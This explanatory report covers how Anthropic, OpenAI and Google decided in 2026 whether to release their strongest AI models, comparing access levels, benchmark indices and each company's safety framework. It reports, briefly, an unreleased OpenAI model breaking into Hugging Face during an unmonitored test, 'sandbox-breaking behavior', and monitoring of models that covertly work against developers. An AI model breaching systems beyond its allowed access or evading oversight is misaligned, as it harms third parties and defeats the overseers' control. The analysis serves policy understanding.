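# Whether a developer with a looser release policy could put the strongest AI model in public hands, and for how long

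## What counts as a public release of a state-of-the-art model

Until 2026, frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest measured capability, routinely sold their best model to anyone who signed up. On 7 April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives as the main reason its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

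People quickly asked what would happen once a less cautious rival had a model equal to Claude Mythos. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models within six to eighteen months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In its announcement, Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Forecasting such a release requires first defining "release" and then "strongest", and neither has an obvious definition.

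### Levels of access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. These schemes sort models largely by technical form, meaning whether the model is offered as an app, a programming interface or a file to download. The disputes of 2026 were more about who gets access and what the developer blocks. Sorting by those two criteria gives five levels.

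The lowest level of release is internal use. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company first spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour, to get some assurance that it would not damage internal systems. A developer can switch off an internal model at any time, but this does not undo any damage the model has already done.

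In a restricted release, the developer or a government approves each customer. Anthropic chose eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations to receive Mythos Preview, according to its *Claude Project Glasswing*. In June 2026, the Trump administration approved the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly 20 in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Customers reach the model through an interface that the developer controls. Shevlane calls this structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as the power to enforce rules of use, monitor use and revoke access. A developer can therefore cut off one customer and keep the rest, although that customer will still know about any software flaws it has already found.

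In a public release with safeguards, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, but the developer blocks or limits dangerous uses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 this way on 9 June 2026. The company disabled it for all users after a US government order of 12 June, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The suspension lasted almost three weeks, according to Xataka (2026). So even a fully public model can become unavailable within days if it runs on servers the developer controls. Copies made by distillation (training another model on the first one's outputs) would survive such a shutdown.

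A public release with few safeguards, which is roughly what people fear from a reckless rival, runs on the same kind of servers. If Anthropic sold its unblocked cyber model to anyone with a credit card, it could add blocks the next week or withdraw the model, but customers would keep every attack tool they had built in the meantime.

An open-weight release is the most public kind. The developer publishes the model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1 (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, or retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* roughly estimates that running a model of eight trillion parameters would take on the order of a hundred high-end Nvidia chips, at about $10,000 a day. That cost would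 stop a hobbyist, but probably not a state or a well-funded criminal group.

### A public model with private abilities

The public can have access to a model without having access to its dangerous abilities. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but if a user asks it to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), a screening program called a classifier blocks the request and an older model answers instead. The same happens with most biology research requests.

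Organisations that want the unblocked abilities must apply for Mythos through one of two vetting programmes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 inside a code-scanning product without passing the cyber vetting. This gives them the model's skill at finding flaws, but Anthropic has limited the product to defensive use.

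OpenAI had made a similar distinction in December 2025. It gave paying ChatGPT users GPT-5.2-Codex and let verified security experts apply for versions with looser filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Codex model, adds trusted access program for cyber defense*.

The distinction changes the answer to any question about timing, such as how long the access gap lasted. The access gap is the time between the first announcement of a withheld or restricted model and the public release of a comparable one by any developer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable 5 as Anthropic's first Mythos-class model for general use. Its release, nine weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, closed the gap for people who want a large program written but, provided that the blocks held, not for people who want working exploits.

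The early evidence on that proviso is thin. Information Age's *Anthropic releases 'Mythos-level' chatbot to public* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, tried to make Fable 5 carry out real multi-step exploitation and found that it passed every turn to the weaker Opus 4.8. In the same article, Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, predicts that such safeguards will fail against even a lazy attacker. O'Reilly tested the model itself, while Guillemet argued from the record of earlier models, so O'Reilly's finding deserves more weight for launch day. But it doesn't show how well the blocks will hold up after months of attempts by thousands of people.

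The number of blocked requests can also change between versions. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the company has removed false alarms, but if it is mistaken, the public has gained some dangerous ability without an announcement.

### What makes a policy permissive

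A permissive policy allows a developer to release a model of a given capability to the public with fewer tests, safeguards or access limits than rivals require. A policy can be looser in at least five respects, so calling a developer "looser" is vague unless one specifies which.

| Dimension | Stricter choice | Looser choice |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Outside groups test the model before release | The developer runs a few tests of its own |
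| Safeguards | Classifiers block whole areas, such as exploit writing | The model's trained refusals are the only barrier |
| Vetting | The developer or a government approves each customer | Anyone can sign up |
| Weights | The parameters stay with the developer | Anyone can download the parameters |
| Speed | Access widens in stages over months | The public gets the model as soon as it is ready |

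Whether Google or Anthropic looks more cautious depends on whether they are ranked by how strictly they vet users or by visible outside checks. When Google presented Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026, it admitted only selected cybersecurity workers at first, which is far stricter vetting than Anthropic applies to Fable 5.2. But Google published Argon's test results itself, and Xataka points out that outsiders could verify little of them because so few had access. Before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone, the UK AI Security Institute and two other outside groups had tested the underlying model.

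In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version because of the danger of disinformation and spam, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. OpenAI published the weights in four steps: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Although OpenAI moved slowly and carefully, its policy on weights was as loose as possible, since it could not have reversed any of the four steps.

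Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained and published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. This is good evidence that others can overtake a staged release. The feared flood of abuse did not follow, and Interconnects counts GPT-2 among the scares that came and went. But the same essay concedes that attacks on software are a far more tangible danger than the largely hypothetical ones, such as biological risks, that people feared from GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about how much harm results when others overtake a staged release.

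### Strongest on which measure

A state-of-the-art model is the most capable model known, by a stated measure on a stated date, whether or not the public can use it. Forecasters mostly use two composite scores as the measure.

The company Artificial Analysis runs the tests for its Intelligence Index itself. Version 5.0.1, of November 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests, mainly of English text. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. None of the nine tests is devoted to hacking or biological weapons, so a model can lead the index even if its developer blocks the abilities that caused the alarm. Fable 5 led it in June 2026, with the weaker Opus 4.8 answering blocked requests. Anthropic had by then taken Fable 5 offline, and Artificial Analysis (2026) named Opus 4.8 the most intelligent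 model that people could use.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, stitches together results from 41 benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Overview* describes. Many models have taken only some of the tests, and the index has to compare them anyway. It borrows a method from school examinations, where different pupils sit papers of different difficulty. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* links by the formula

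$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The ARC-AGI puzzles have a difficulty of 145.4 and a steep slope, so a model at 140 should score about 25% and a model at 150 about 72%. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, then sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model's score has a 90% interval, and a lead smaller than those intervals may not be real.

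Scores from different versions of either index cannot be compared. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.0 in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. The score fell because the company had switched to harder tests. Artificial Analysis lists nine versions from January to November 2026 in its history and has since moved to a tenth. Older models do not always get a new score promptly. On 2 November, Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models he could match.

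Epoch AI's index has a less obvious form of the same problem. Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results arrive, so an old model's score can change even when the model hasn't. Anthropic also computes its own version of the index, and it revised the Mythos Preview system card to distinguish that version from the public leaderboard. The two versions use different scales, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

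### What a forecaster has to judge

Graham's range of six to eighteen months combines several judgements. A forecaster does better to specify the level of access, the measure and the date, and then make each judgement separately.

1. Whether a developer with a looser policy has the capability. A high index score is only partial evidence, because a model can match the leader on coding tests and still fall short at writing exploits.
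2. Whether that developer would choose a public release. Having an equal model does not imply selling it to everyone: on the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and meant to give it only to a small set of companies.
3. Whether a government would allow it. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol at Washington's request, and said openly that it did not want such a process to become the norm.
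4. How soon others would release something comparable. This fixes the permissive lead, the time for which the looser developer offers the strongest public model because stricter developers hold theirs back. A stricter developer can end that lead by releasing its own model with safeguards, or prevent it by doing so first, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

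## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google require before a release

Whether a developer would sell a model as strong as Claude Mythos to everyone depends partly on what it has promised not to do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a written policy for models that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's main one are each 21 pages long and use different terms, and much of their content is unrelated to releases.

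To find the relevant parts of each company's policy, a reader can ask which abilities the developer tracks, how strong an ability must be before a duty begins, what the duty is, whether it starts during training or only at release, who decides, who checks the decision, and how easily the company can change the text. The last question matters because a promise that a company can delete next week is closer to a forecast of its own behaviour than a binding commitment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, addresses similar questions, including the conditions for halting development and oversight arrangements.

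### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It has four capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which Anthropic thinks stronger safeguards are due:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
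- **New chemical and biological weapons.** A well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose scarce skill is now the main barrier to designing such a weapon. The weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as Covid-19 did.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the model and give it wide access, and it acts and deceives well enough that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
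- **Automated research.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

Hacking is not on the list, although Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 mainly because of its hacking ability. Version 3.1 of the policy had taken effect five days before Anthropic announced that decision. Anthropic's change log has no later entry about removing a cyber threshold, so version 3.1 almost certainly had none either. The policy's thresholds therefore did not oblige Anthropic to withhold the model on cyber grounds, and different managers could have chosen otherwise without breaching them.

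Anthropic may pause development whenever it sees fit, even if no rule requires a pause. Anthropic (2026) added a sentence to its new policy in April 2026 to confirm this, after some readers found the policy unclear on the point.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. It expects to carry out its plan whatever other companies do. It won't promise to follow the recommendations alone, because it thinks a careful developer that stopped by itself would let less careful ones take the lead. Until February 2026, its policy contained a firmer pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

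For known weapons, Anthropic's plan is close to the recommendation. Anthropic plans to keep at least its present protections, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers that screen for dangerous biology and chemistry, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the blocks, and controls against theft of the model. The recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

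The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry is wider for new weapons. Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to share its analysis of the threat with policymakers. It recommends that the industry be able to withstand even well-funded attackers, which would probably take security around the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. This is the only row in which Anthropic does not say how its own practice will compare with its recommendations. A reader who mistakes the recommendations for commitments would therefore overestimate what the company has promised on the risk with the greatest possible harm.

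#### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic explains its decisions in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a given date and some models in internal use. Anthropic must describe the risk that remains after its safeguards, state which thresholds it believes it has crossed, and explain why the benefits justify the risk.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are not timed to model releases, so a model can reach the public between two reports. If that model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish a risk analysis when it deploys the model. Otherwise, the next Risk Report will cover it, perhaps months after customers start using it.

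Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether its assessment is adequate and what to deploy. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

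Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a report if it covers a model beyond the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They receive the report with almost nothing blacked out, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

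These rules are good for getting a candid opinion, but the reviewers cannot stop a release, and they normally receive the report after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and hopes to complete reviews earlier in future. A separate yearly check by a third party covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

#### Changing the rules

Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

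Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months, but in 2024 it finished one round three days late. It reported the lapse, and the next version of its policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the extra days had allowed better tests and that a three-month interval encouraged rushed ones. That reason is sensible, but Anthropic could extend a deadline it had missed without approval from anyone outside the company.

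Applying the thresholds requires a lot of judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the automated-research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In July it revised the threshold again. The threshold now remains uncrossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic argues that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant pace does not indicate.

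### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity (including hacking), and AI self-improvement. It focuses on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each category has two thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and a model at the Critical level creates a danger with no real precedent. For cybersecurity, OpenAI defines them as follows:

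- **High.** The model removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers today. It does so by automating whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations.
- **Critical.** With no human help, the model finds and exploits zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal alone.

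In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish on its own when connected to laboratory equipment. For self-improvement, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical if it can fully automate research.

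At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model against theft during development. If the model reaches that level in biology or hacking, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. For hacking, it also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, the requirements begin during training, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

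OpenAI can justify a release on one or more of three grounds: users can't get dangerous help from the model, monitoring will catch abusers in time, or the customers are trustworthy. A public release mostly can't rely on the third ground, so it depends more on blocking dangerous help and on monitoring.

#### The Safety Advisory Group

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can ask for deeper tests, such as trials with human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the safeguards in a second report. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy.

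OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, since the framework expressly bars the group from blocking a decision by delay. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. Outsiders test the model or its safeguards only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Changes to the framework follow the same procedure as releases, with the group recommending and leadership deciding.

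#### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says its older framework is still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

The newer document covers much smaller disasters, those with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model as categories. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for most categories. In hacking and biology, the definitions of tiers 2 and 3 repeat those of High and Critical almost word for word.

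OpenAI's rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the company gives no figure for "acceptable". It also does not attach a specific duty to each tier, so the document has no equivalent of the instruction to halt development at the Critical level. According to the document, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

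#### The first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule sixteen months after writing it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its forthcoming model Astra. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold.

The framework, read literally, called for OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It also isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. This arguably complied with the framework, because OpenAI was specifying the missing safeguards as it went and stopped whatever fell short of them. But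 it specified them in blog posts within a few weeks. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, yet the framework still had no Critical standard when Astra reached that level.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had concluded that the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Astra's abilities were one reason for the rewrite. The other was a test in July during which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do. It now requires a new form of monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial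 and reward) for its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing cost.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the start of December 2026, though it has published several texts that could feed into it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from internal use to release. The company also said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because more time was needed to meet its safety standards.

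The November post also says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, whereas the 2025 framework has the group review every release it covers. The post may use the weaker verb because it also deals with earlier stages. Outsiders can't tell whether that is the reason until OpenAI publishes the new text.

It is also unclear how many people at OpenAI now do this work. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. But OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

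### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google's equivalent is the Frontier Safety Framework, which its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, first published in May 2024. Google revised it in February and September 2025, and a later version could change the details below.

Google's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no countermeasures. In the September 2025 version, Google set levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for hacking, for harmful manipulation and for automating AI research. It also described an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. A model reaches the level for weapons or hacking when it gives attackers enough extra help to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

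Google's tests include alert thresholds, and it examines a model more closely if it passes one, because the model may be near a critical level. If the model has reached a critical level for misuse, Google must develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that they reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Google makes the model generally available only after one of its own governance bodies has accepted the safety case. Outside experts may contribute but cannot veto the decision.

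Much therefore depends on that governance body. Unlike OpenAI, Google has no second, higher cyber level at which development has to stop.

### The three policies side by side

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which abilities? | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biology and chemistry, hacking, self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated research; loss of control (exploratory) |
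| What level triggers a duty? | Four thresholds, none for hacking | High and Critical in each category | A critical capability level in each area |
| What is the duty? | Keep or extend present safeguards, publish the reasoning | High: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Critical: halt development until standards exist | A safety case that the risk is acceptable |
| Training or release? | Mostly continuous, with reports every three to six months | High: mainly release. Critical: training as well | Mainly general release |
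| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Who checks? | Board and trust; outside reviewers in some cases | Board committee; outside testers if OpenAI sees a need | Outside experts if Google sees a need |
| Who can change the text? | The board, after consulting the trust | Leadership, on the group's advice | Google |

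### One model under all three policies

Suppose a developer wants to publicly release a finished model with strong cyber skills and moderate biology skills. The model finds unknown flaws in a browser or operating system and writes working exploits when given only the software's name. It succeeds against many well-defended systems with no human help. Science graduates get clearly better laboratory advice from it than from a search engine, but most of them still fail to make a known dangerous agent, and it can't replace a leading specialist.

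Anthropic's policy would allow it to release the model. The model's hacking skill crosses no threshold, and the thresholds don't require Anthropic to block any requests for exploits. If the model's help in biology counts as "significant", Anthropic must keep its ASL-3 protections on the model, which it plans to do anyway. If the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must also publish an analysis of the model's risks.

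Employees who believed that the model could cripple hospitals and power grids could still make that case in the Risk Report, which must explain how Anthropic chooses which catastrophic risks to assess and must weigh overall risk against benefit. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then decide, with no rule about hacking to guide them.

At OpenAI, the same model would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 text, the company would have to stop developing it until it had specified adequate safeguards, and could release it only once its chief executive judged that those safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. The halt would be an obstacle, but it could be short, since with Astra OpenAI took 25 days to go from the first warning to a formal designation and a published account of its safeguards.

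A slightly weaker model, one that needed a skilled person to choose the targets and repair the exploits that failed, would probably count only as High. OpenAI could then keep developing it and release it publicly with blocks and monitoring. The classification therefore depends heavily on how the company's own staff interpret phrases such as "many" systems and "without human intervention". Needing a skilled person's help would make no difference under Anthropic's policy.

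It is less clear how OpenAI would classify the biology result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) points out that OpenAI doesn't specify whether a High model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or all of them. The hypothetical model enables a few novices. OpenAI would probably treat it as High, because OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots existed, and tends to assume the worst when in doubt. The model would then need biology safeguards as well.

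Under Google's framework, the model would very likely reach the critical level for hacking and might pass only the early warning threshold for biology. Google could make it generally available once its governance body accepted a safety case. The weaker version would probably face the same requirement, because Google's definition is based on added harm, and a model can add a lot of harm while a person is still directing it.

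All three policies leave a route to a public release. For this model, OpenAI's route is the longest and Anthropic's is the shortest, even though Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic's route would not be the longest for a model with a different mix of skills either. If the model were weak at hacking but could help experts design a new pathogen, OpenAI's policy would again call for a halt, while Anthropic would plan to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use.

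The written thresholds are poor evidence of how cautious a developer will be. They are better evidence of what it can do without breaking its own policy. Each of these companies could publicly release a model that is very good at hacking and still comply with its policy.

### Whether the texts bind their authors

Critics of OpenAI's framework have made much the same complaint from the start. Stein-Perlman argues that the High standard has almost no content, because OpenAI promises safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and such safeguards would by definition be enough for any model, however dangerous. The framework lists kinds of safeguards but does not specify how certain OpenAI must be that they work. He also expects OpenAI's leadership to do what it wants, and doubts that the advisory group or the board would stop it.

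His strongest evidence is a comparison with the first version of the framework, in which OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its test results. He writes that the company ignored this promise, and version 2 replaced it with outside testing at OpenAI's discretion. He considers the new wording weaker but more honest. He also praises version 2 for its clearer structure and for covering the danger that a misaligned model poses inside the company.

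Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to a different change: version 2 stopped tracking persuasion, which the first version had covered. OpenAI says in the framework that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and needs remedies across society. Mowshowitz agrees that society must respond too but denies that this excuses OpenAI. In May 2026, OpenAI brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation" in the document it wrote to satisfy regulators. The company still prefers to deal with this risk by monitoring after release, so it is unlikely to delay a launch.

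The developers have a reasonable defense of vague requirements. Exact tests go out of date quickly, and a fixed checklist can force a company to take the wrong steps. Anthropic used to attach specific lists of controls to future levels of ability, but dropped them because it found them too rigid. It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. Anthropic concedes that, under this approach, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A flexible standard can still constrain a company if someone independent applies it, but these companies mostly apply their standards to themselves.

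In November 2026, OpenAI took a step towards independent checks by giving four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to some of its internal models, code and monitoring records. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the organisations' remits were very narrow and that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal chat, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

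Even full access would answer only part of the question about releases. Going by the tasks described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors mainly study whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. Apollo, for example, looks for models that covertly work against their developers. None of the four appears to focus on whether a subscriber could persuade the public version to write an exploit.

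Both companies say they would prefer common rules. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to put its recommendations into effect is probably through third parties with authority over all frontier developers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, describes OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits, under which a company would prove that its safeguards are adequate each time its model is about to pass a limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

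## How the three developers released their strongest models in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all wrote policies that can permit a public release, and in 2026 all three released models to the public under those policies. By mid-November, anyone willing to pay for the right plan could use each company's newest flagship model. The companies mainly restricted the ability to attack software, each in a different way. Anthropic sells one model in two versions, a public one with blocks and an unblocked one for vetted customers. OpenAI built a separate model for hacking. Google gave selected security workers access about two weeks early.

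The last column of the table gives the date when customers could use the model, or a comparable one from the same developer, without individual vetting.

| Model | Announced | Who got it first | What the developer held back | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Project Glasswing partners | The whole model | Claude Fable 5, 9 June |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April | Vetted security customers | The whole model | GPT-5.5, a general model, 23 April |
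| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | Everyone | Help with cyberattacks (safeguards on trial) | Same day |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Fable: everyone. Mythos: selected partners | In Fable: risky cyber, biology and chemistry requests, and distillation | Fable 5, same day |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | Customers approved by the US government | The whole model | 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August (warning), 3 September (launch) | Security customers | Exploit writing | Most paying customers, soon after 3 September |
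| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Fable: everyone. Mythos: vetted partners | In Fable: risky cyber and biology requests | Fable 5.1, same day |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | No customers | The whole model | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Fairwind partners | The whole model | 13 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | Some Fairwind partners | The whole model | 10 November |
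| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Selected Daybreak Red customers | The whole model | GPT-6.2 Astra, with blocks, 17 November |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Fable: everyone. Mythos: vetted organisations | In Fable: risky cyber requests and most biology research | Fable 5.2, same day |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Most paying customers | Higher-risk cyber requests | Same day |

Some of the November dates are more certain than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November in a post on X, which ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 is undated, but Mediasat gives the release date as 9 November. That was a Monday, the day given in Denar.mk's Macedonian report, *Anthropic шокираше*. The date of Carbon's public release comes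 from a press report, Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026).

### Anthropic: one model, two products

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks while it approved more users. Project Glasswing, its programme for giving the model to organisations that defend important software, began with about fifty members. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the programme added roughly 150 more in over fifteen countries, about quadrupling its size. More members fix more software, but they also have more employees who could misuse their access or let a password leak.

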